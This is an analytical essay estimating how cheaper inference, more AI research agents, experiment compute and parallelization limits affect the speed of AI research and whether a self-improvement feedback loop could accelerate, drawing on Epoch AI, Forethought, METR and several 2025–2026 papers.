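Epoch AI modelled a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with 1 trillion parameters. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, total output rose with batch size up to about 870 requests, after which the chips' arithmetic speed limited it. At that batch size, each request would receive about 770 tokens per second if the chips ran at their peak rates.

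Reducing the batch to 200 requests would raise the speed by roughly 35%, to about 1,030 tokens per second, but would cut the rack's total output by 69%. Even after the 25% gain, a laboratory that wanted this extra speed would get less than half as much work from its chips as it did before the saving.

Longer prompts change the estimate even more. Epoch AI estimated that the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could write 20 billion tokens per second for requests with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Offsetting that 40-fold drop would take about 17 successive 20% cuts in serving cost. The estimate assumes that no request reuses a stored cache, so the drop should be smaller for agents that do.

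When KV caches already fill the available memory, a faster kernel speeds up the existing copies but doesn't make room for more. If those copies write continuously, the laboratory still gets 25% more work from them. But agents often wait for a test or a program to finish, and their caches may stay in memory while they wait. For an agent that used to spend half its time waiting, cutting writing time by 20% shortens the whole job by only 10%, which gives the factor of 1.11 in the table.

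More memory lets a rack hold more agents but hardly increases the amount of text it can write. In Epoch AI's model, Kimi's parameters take up 500 gigabytes and each 128,000-token history takes up about 4.5 gigabytes. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory, enough for about 2,900 agents with histories that long, and a GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes, enough for about 4,500. Both racks read memory at the same speed, which would limit either to about 125,000 tokens per second, so each agent on a full GB300 would run more slowly.

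Neither rack is likely to run this full when serving customers. Even at peak rates, each agent on a full GB200 rack would write only 43 tokens per second, and Epoch AI's comparison with real tests suggests that the chips reach about 30% of their maximum memory speed. Serving customers who expect 35 tokens per second would therefore require smaller batches, which would leave much of the memory empty. Memory is more likely to limit the number of research agents working in the background, where slow answers matter less.

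### What to measure first

The ratio of a range's high end to its low end determines how many successive 20% cuts would change the estimate as much as moving from one end to the other.

| Uncertain quantity | Range | High ÷ low | Equivalent number of 20% cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers OpenAI could run in 2025 | 400,000 to 300 million | 750 | 30 |
| Tokens per workday | 240,000 to 8 million | 33 | 16 |
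| GPT-5's active parameters | 50 to 300 billion | 6 | 8 |
| Share of chip capacity doing useful work | 5% to 30% | 6 | 8 |
| OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 | 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| Capacity factor from the GPT-5.6 savings | 1.25 to 1.44 | 1.15 | 0.6 |

The first row is Denain and colleagues' 90% interval for their estimate. It combines several of the uncertainties in the rows below. Thirty 20% cuts would reduce the cost of a token to about a thousandth of its original level. Better software for the same model and chips could raise output by a factor of 20 at most, so it could not by itself move the estimate from one end of the interval to the other.

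Tokens per workday is the first figure to improve, because the best figures come from software tasks and nobody has published an equivalent for a broad sample of AI research. A laboratory could produce one from its own records, using tasks where it knows how long a skilled person would take. It would need to count the tokens that agents wrote, read without a cache and reread from a cache, weight each type by the chip time it used, and include failed attempts.

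The share of chips given to AI researchers should be measured next. Dean's 4% is a guess. A true share of 1% would cut the estimated number of AI researchers to a quarter, and 8% would double it. Outsiders can't calculate the share from spending at list prices, but the laboratories could publish it without revealing how their models work.

Laboratories can count the tokens their chips produce, so they don't need to estimate active parameters or useful capacity. Outsiders can avoid some of the guesswork by using speed tests of open models, as Epoch AI did for its worldwide estimate of 33 to 171 million agents running at once. That range spans only a factor of five, partly because the estimate doesn't depend on how many tokens make up a day's work.

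Estimates of chip stocks need less new work because Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* already gives 90% intervals for the largest developers, based on evidence such as their power capacity and spending, though its estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are much less certain. A more precise figure for OpenAI's recent serving savings would help least, since using 1.44 instead of 1.25 changes the estimated number of AI researchers by only 15%.

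## Whether more AI researchers make research faster

A laboratory that spends a 20% saving on 25% more AI researchers won't necessarily make 25% more progress. Some of the new researchers will repeat what others are doing, and some will wait for chips to test their ideas. Economists usually describe the effect of adding researchers with a power law:

speed of research = constant × (number of researchers)^λ

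The speed of research is the rate at which AI software improves, with the chips and the current quality of the software held fixed. If the parallel exponent, λ, is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. Lower values mean a smaller gain.

| λ | Speed with 1.25 times the researchers | With twice as many | With 900 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 30 |
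| 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 900 |
| 1.4 | 1.37 | 2.64 | 14,000 |

The gain from a 20% saving ranges from 5% to 37%, depending on λ. For the enormous workforces in forecasts of automated research, λ determines whether the speed-up is useful or so large that it is hard to imagine.

### Where the values come from

The value of 1.4 is based on the most data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averaged estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill had made for three subfields of AI research. Ho and Whitfill used historical records of progress and measured each subfield's labour by the number of people who had published papers in it.

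An exponent above 1 would mean that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. That may happen in a small, young field, but computing power also grew quickly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the returns to research look too high. Counting authors can also make the estimate too high or too low, depending on which neighbouring fields the count leaves out.

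The value of 1 is mostly a modelling convenience. Naam points out that in an illustrative model that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published with Forethought in 2025, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers.

Nobody has measured 0.2 or 0.5 for AI research, but interviews with people who do the work suggest values in that part of the range. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine a company that replaced every employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would give it 900 times as much mental labour. The company would have enough additional chips to run the copies, while its computing power for experiments and training kept growing at the usual rate. The researchers guessed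 that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast.

A 900-fold increase that doubles the speed of research implies a λ of 0.10, and one that raises it twentyfold implies 0.44. At those values, 25% more researchers would make research 2% to 10% faster. These estimates rest on five people's guesses about a hypothetical company, which are weak evidence. Part of the 900-fold increase also came from faster thinking, which saves time even on work that can't be divided among researchers, so adding only more copies would probably help less.

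λ may also change with the size of the workforce. A laboratory with ten researchers might get nearly the full benefit of an eleventh, even if its 900-fold expansion went badly. A laboratory that already runs hundreds of thousands of AI researchers would get less from the next 25%.

### Experiments need the same chips

Most of the people Forethought interviewed thought the time experiments take to run would be the main limit on progress. Testing a new training method usually means training a model, and one interviewee said experiments were already waiting in a queue for chips. When chips are that scarce, adding researchers mostly lengthens the queue.

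Inference Magazine goes further and argues that a laboratory short of computing power for experiments should run no AI researchers if their ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers. The AI researchers would take up chips that could run experiments instead. The article quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the programme would go about five times as fast with ten times the computing power. That guess implies an exponent of 0.7 for computing power, which is higher than any the interviews suggest for labour.

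We can use that guess to work out how much AI researchers must improve experiments to justify the chips they use. If a laboratory moves a tenth of its experiment chips to AI researchers, running fewer experiments slows research by about 7%, since 0.9^0.7 = 0.93. To make up for this, the AI researchers must make the remaining experiments at least 8% more productive. If serving cost falls by 20%, the same researchers need only 8% of the chips, and a 6% improvement is enough to justify using them.

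Running no AI researchers makes sense only if people already fill the chips with well-chosen, correctly written experiments. OpenAI has evidently decided to run some. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, so it could still be fairly small. Much of the agents' work is also coding and troubleshooting, which can justify the chips they use even if none of their research ideas are any good.

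#### Choosing better experiments

If only one experiment in fifty leads to a useful improvement, a researcher who can raise that to one in twenty-five does as much good as doubling the number of chips available for experiments. One of Forethought's interviewees thought a few experiments probably account for most of the value, so AI that could recognise them in advance would greatly speed up research. Another doubted this, saying that many people are already good at choosing experiments and that random variation in the results limits how much better anyone can get.

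Whether more AI researchers make research faster depends mainly on how good they are. With 25% more of the same AI researchers, a laboratory would apply the same judgement to the same list of ideas, but it could look into more of them before deciding how to use its chips.

Extra AI researchers help more with small experiments, where writing the code often takes longer than running it. The interviewees said abundant AI labour could allow many more of these experiments, remove subtle errors and stop unpromising runs early. Large experiments would gain less because researchers usually find the bugs in smaller trials first.

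Small experiments can mislead, however. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide a model's training. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a lab that tested it only on the small models could have dropped one of the field's most useful methods.

#### Whether labour can replace computing power

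The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce computing power. When it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits how fast research can go, and at zero, extra labour is useless without more computing power.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, estimated the elasticity for AI research. They studied how OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek had changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024 as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which suggests that labour can easily replace computing power. The estimate was −0.10, in effect zero, when they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could run.

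An invented example shows how the same data can give both results. Suppose the price of computation falls to a tenth and a company responds by buying 30 times as much per employee. It seems to have readily replaced labour with computing power. But suppose its largest models have also grown, so that a realistic experiment needs 30 times as much computation. The company can run as many of these experiments per employee as before, even though each costs three times as much, so measured in experiments it hasn't replaced any labour.

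Whitfill and Wu preferred the estimate based on experiments, but its inputs were weak. They didn't know how much computing power each company used for research, so they estimated it from the company's training runs, using a single ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This came close to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which makes it hard to detect any substitution. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

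The central disagreement is over whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone can't produce runaway progress, according to Chan and colleagues. More efficient algorithms wouldn't remove the limit, because the laboratory would also use them to train larger models, and experiments would have to grow too. But researchers can already predict some results from very small models, and AI researchers could improve those predictions. A laboratory could also stop enlarging its models for a while and use better software to reduce the compute each experiment needs.

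### How much research can happen at once

A laboratory with plenty of chips would still face limits on dividing the work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. However many engineers join the project, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them. They usually have to do this several times, and each round has to wait for the one before.

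Standard growth models allow returns to diminish as researchers are added, but they still assume that enough researchers could produce any speed of progress. Trammell replaces this assumption with a ceiling:

effective research = the smaller of research inputs and parallelization technology

Parallelization technology is anything that lets people or AI systems divide research, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results. A simulator for testing many factory layouts at once would count, as would software for coordinating teams of agents. Suppose a laboratory's tools allow at most 100,000 AI researchers to work productively, and it already has that many. If cheaper inference lets it run another 25,000, research won't go any faster until somebody improves the tools.

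Adding AI researchers can speed up research only so far, for two reasons. Training runs and experiments contain steps that depend on earlier steps, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't finish any one of them sooner. The researchers also have to avoid duplicating plans, learn from one another's results and spread themselves across promising directions. The agent teams that gained speed but little else as they grew from 10 to 100 members may have been close to this limit.

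Trammell thinks society has usually had too few researchers to reach the ceiling. If so, historical data can't reveal where it is, and an exponent estimated from that data may fail for workforces thousands of times larger. What happens once AI does all the research then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

| Growth of parallelization technology | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs | Progress accelerates as the standard models predict |
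| Slower than research inputs, but faster than the technology the research improves | Progress still accelerates without limit, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough for steady exponential growth | Progress may become faster than today, but does not keep accelerating |

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and instructions, without years of education, and they can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling on research speed considerably when AI takes over from human researchers, but it would be a one-time gain.

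He also mentions ways automation could speed up research without adding researchers. AI researchers may improve their judgement much faster than people can, and they presumably won't leave to found competing companies. They may one day think in more varied ways than a human team of the same size, although copies of current models share far too many biases for that.

Trammell suggests measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Without a fixed period, a large group could look bad at dividing the work when it had only run out of easy improvements. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how far investment can raise the ceiling.

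### When the feedback loop accelerates

More AI researchers can have a larger effect in the long run than the first table suggests, because they can improve the software they run on. Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. If better software halves the compute each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many, which makes research 2^λ times as fast.

Meanwhile, the research gets harder. The easiest improvements come first, so each doubling in the quality of the software takes more work than the last. If it takes 2^β times as much work, then

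time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(β − λ)

When λ is larger than β, each doubling comes sooner than the one before and progress accelerates. When they are equal, progress continues at a steady rate. When λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer and the loop fades out, although it still adds some progress before then. Researchers often write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ ÷ β.

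Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, about as long as training efficiency has recently taken to double, progress becomes ten times as fast after roughly 17 months.

A λ below 1 doesn't by itself prevent acceleration. If software has improved at a steady rate while the number of researchers grew, then r, the ratio of λ to β, equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of the number of researchers. Historical data therefore give a better estimate of this ratio than of λ or β alone. If λ is lower than Chan and colleagues' figure, β may be lower too.

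The next table keeps their ratio of about 1.39 and their first doubling of 4.5 months, but changes λ.

| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Total software improvement before progress is ten times as fast | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.01 | 76% | 370-fold | 17 months |
| 1 | 0.72 | 82% | 3,900-fold | 23 months |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 91% | 15 million-fold | 44 months |
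| 0.2 | 0.14 | 96% | About 10¹⁸-fold | 9 years |

All four rows meet the condition for acceleration, but software on a fixed set of chips can hardly become 10¹⁸ times better. With a low λ, the loop would probably reach physical limits before progress became anywhere near ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 because of these limits, and that nobody knows how much software can improve before then.

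The formula also leaves out the time it takes to go round the loop. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that growth can't head towards infinity at a finite date unless that time rapidly approaches zero. Training runs at the largest laboratories can take three months or more, but in Chan and colleagues' example, the third doubling would take only 2.6 months. The laboratory could train an existing model further instead of training a new one from scratch, or use more efficient methods to shorten its runs, but Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far either can go.

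### Why serving savings are a weak source of acceleration

A cut in serving costs fits the formula well because it adds AI researchers directly, but it does little to speed up the next cut. Suppose a laboratory's engineers took six months to find a 20% cut. At λ = 0.5, the resulting 25% larger workforce could do the same amount of work in about 5.4 months. If the next 20% cut takes 12% more work, it would again take about six months.

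The savings are also limited, since better software for an unchanged model on the same chips can raise output by a factor of only about 3.3 to 20 in total. Achieving that full increase would make research 1.8 to 4.5 times as fast at λ = 0.5, but only 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast at λ = 0.2. Either gain would be useful to a laboratory, but the loop would then stop because no further savings of this kind would remain.

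Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of episode a growth spurt. A spurt can also end before the software reaches this limit, if AI speeds up only some parts of the software and the other parts come to account for most of the cost. AI progress could therefore accelerate for a while and then slow down even if nothing goes wrong.

The loop can keep accelerating only if models improve. One kind of improvement is a smaller model that does the same work as a larger one. This adds researchers, as more efficient serving does, but has much more room to continue. The other kind is a more capable model trained with the same chips. Chan and colleagues treat such a model as equivalent to proportionally more researchers, an assumption they describe as potentially questionable. The assumption could be too cautious, because even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.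 Existing estimates of r also measure improvements in training, and nobody knows whether improvements in inference follow the same pattern.

### Whether the loop is strong enough

Eth and Davidson's case for acceleration assumes that AI can replace people in every part of the research. The same hardware can then run more AI researchers each time the software improves, and their illustrative model assumes that research output grows in proportion to the number of researchers (λ = 1). Under these assumptions, progress accelerates as long as each doubling in software quality takes less than twice as much work as the last. The argument also requires enough experiments and enough separate work for a workforce equivalent to millions of top researchers.

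Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, between 1.2 and 1.9, support this case, but the uncertainty is large. Their 90% intervals for the three subfields run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so the data for the first two are compatible with a loop that fades out. Chan and colleagues conclude that runaway progress is possible and worth preparing for.

Cunningham and colleagues study the loop as it works now, while people still do much of the research. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and puts Claude Opus 4.8 one point above Claude Opus 4.7. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling research effort doubles efficiency in the long run, because both have roughly tripled each year. To sustain acceleration, a 4.5-point gain must therefore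 roughly double research effort, which means about 15% more effort for each point.

They compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Tests from early 2025 hadn't clearly shown any benefit, while Anthropic's staff later estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop fell short of the threshold even with a self-reported figure that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high.

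The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In the same calculation, those gains give 2% to 4% per point, which would make the loop about 3 to 7 times too weak. But in one of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and a genuine fourfold gain would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise as AI takes over more of the research.

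Their paper allows a second check that depends directly on the number of AI researchers. Older estimates of how training substitutes for inference imply that one point on the index is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Research effort rises by that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending used to run them. Even at 30%, laboratories would have to spend about half of their research budgets on AI researchers to reach the threshold, and no laboratory has published the share it spends.

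Naam is more pessimistic. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He assumes that improving AI meets diminishing returns at every step, even when AI does all the research and coding. He calls the calculation tentative and expects to update it as the data change. He still predicts very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology.

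These estimates conflict less than they seem. A loop that is too weak while people do half the work can become strong enough when they do none of it, because each improvement then speeds up the whole process instead of only the automated part. The main disagreement is over what happens after full automation. Naam expects diminishing returns to keep holding the loop back, while Chan and colleagues think the growing number and ability of AI researchers could overcome them.

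### What laboratories' own figures show

OpenAI's records seem to offer a direct test. By Naam's account, token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. Treating tokens as researchers and experiments as progress would give

λ = log(1.6) ÷ log(124) = 0.10

which would mean that 25% more AI researchers speed up research by about 2%. But neither substitution is sound.

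Tokens measure only the agents' activity, not the work of the people alongside them. People did most of the work at the start, so multiplying the agents' small part by 124 didn't multiply total research labour by 124. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in August. If an agent-workday counted as much as a human one, and agents had done almost nothing before, total labour would have grown about fourfold. The same 1.6-fold rise in experiments would then imply an exponent of 0.33. That exponent isn't λ either, but the change shows how much the estimate depends on how labour is counted.

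Many of the extra tokens also went to work that doesn't start new experiments, such as watching training runs and answering technical questions. An agent that catches a fault in a long run may save weeks without increasing the number of experiments.

The number of experiments is an equally poor measure of progress. Researchers may have run larger or better-designed experiments, and one important result can be worth more than a hundred routine tests. OpenAI notes that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, as use of its coding agent grew and its computing power increased significantly. The extra chips could have raised the number even without agents. To estimate λ, OpenAI would have to vary the number of AI researchers while holding the chips, model and human staff constant, then measure how much the software improved.

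Agent activity increased hugely, but the number of experiments did not increase nearly as much, as one would expect if chips or human decisions were limiting them. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time, and computing power may become a tighter limit as other obstacles disappear.

Evidence from Anthropic better supports acceleration. According to *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a post by an OpenAI employee, Anthropic gave METR's staff extensive access to study how much the company's AI research had accelerated. METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) quotes METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR was confident that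 faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration.

Critics objected that Anthropic had removed a lot of data from the public report, and that the company's spending on computing power was growing faster than its models' abilities. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully answer the second objection, since chips used for experiments could also have contributed. The study also relied on Anthropic's internal index of ability, which outsiders can't check.

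If METR's guess is right, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8. That speedup could have come from 1.8 times as much effective research labour if λ is 1, about 3 times as much if λ is 0.5, or 19 times as much if λ is 0.2.
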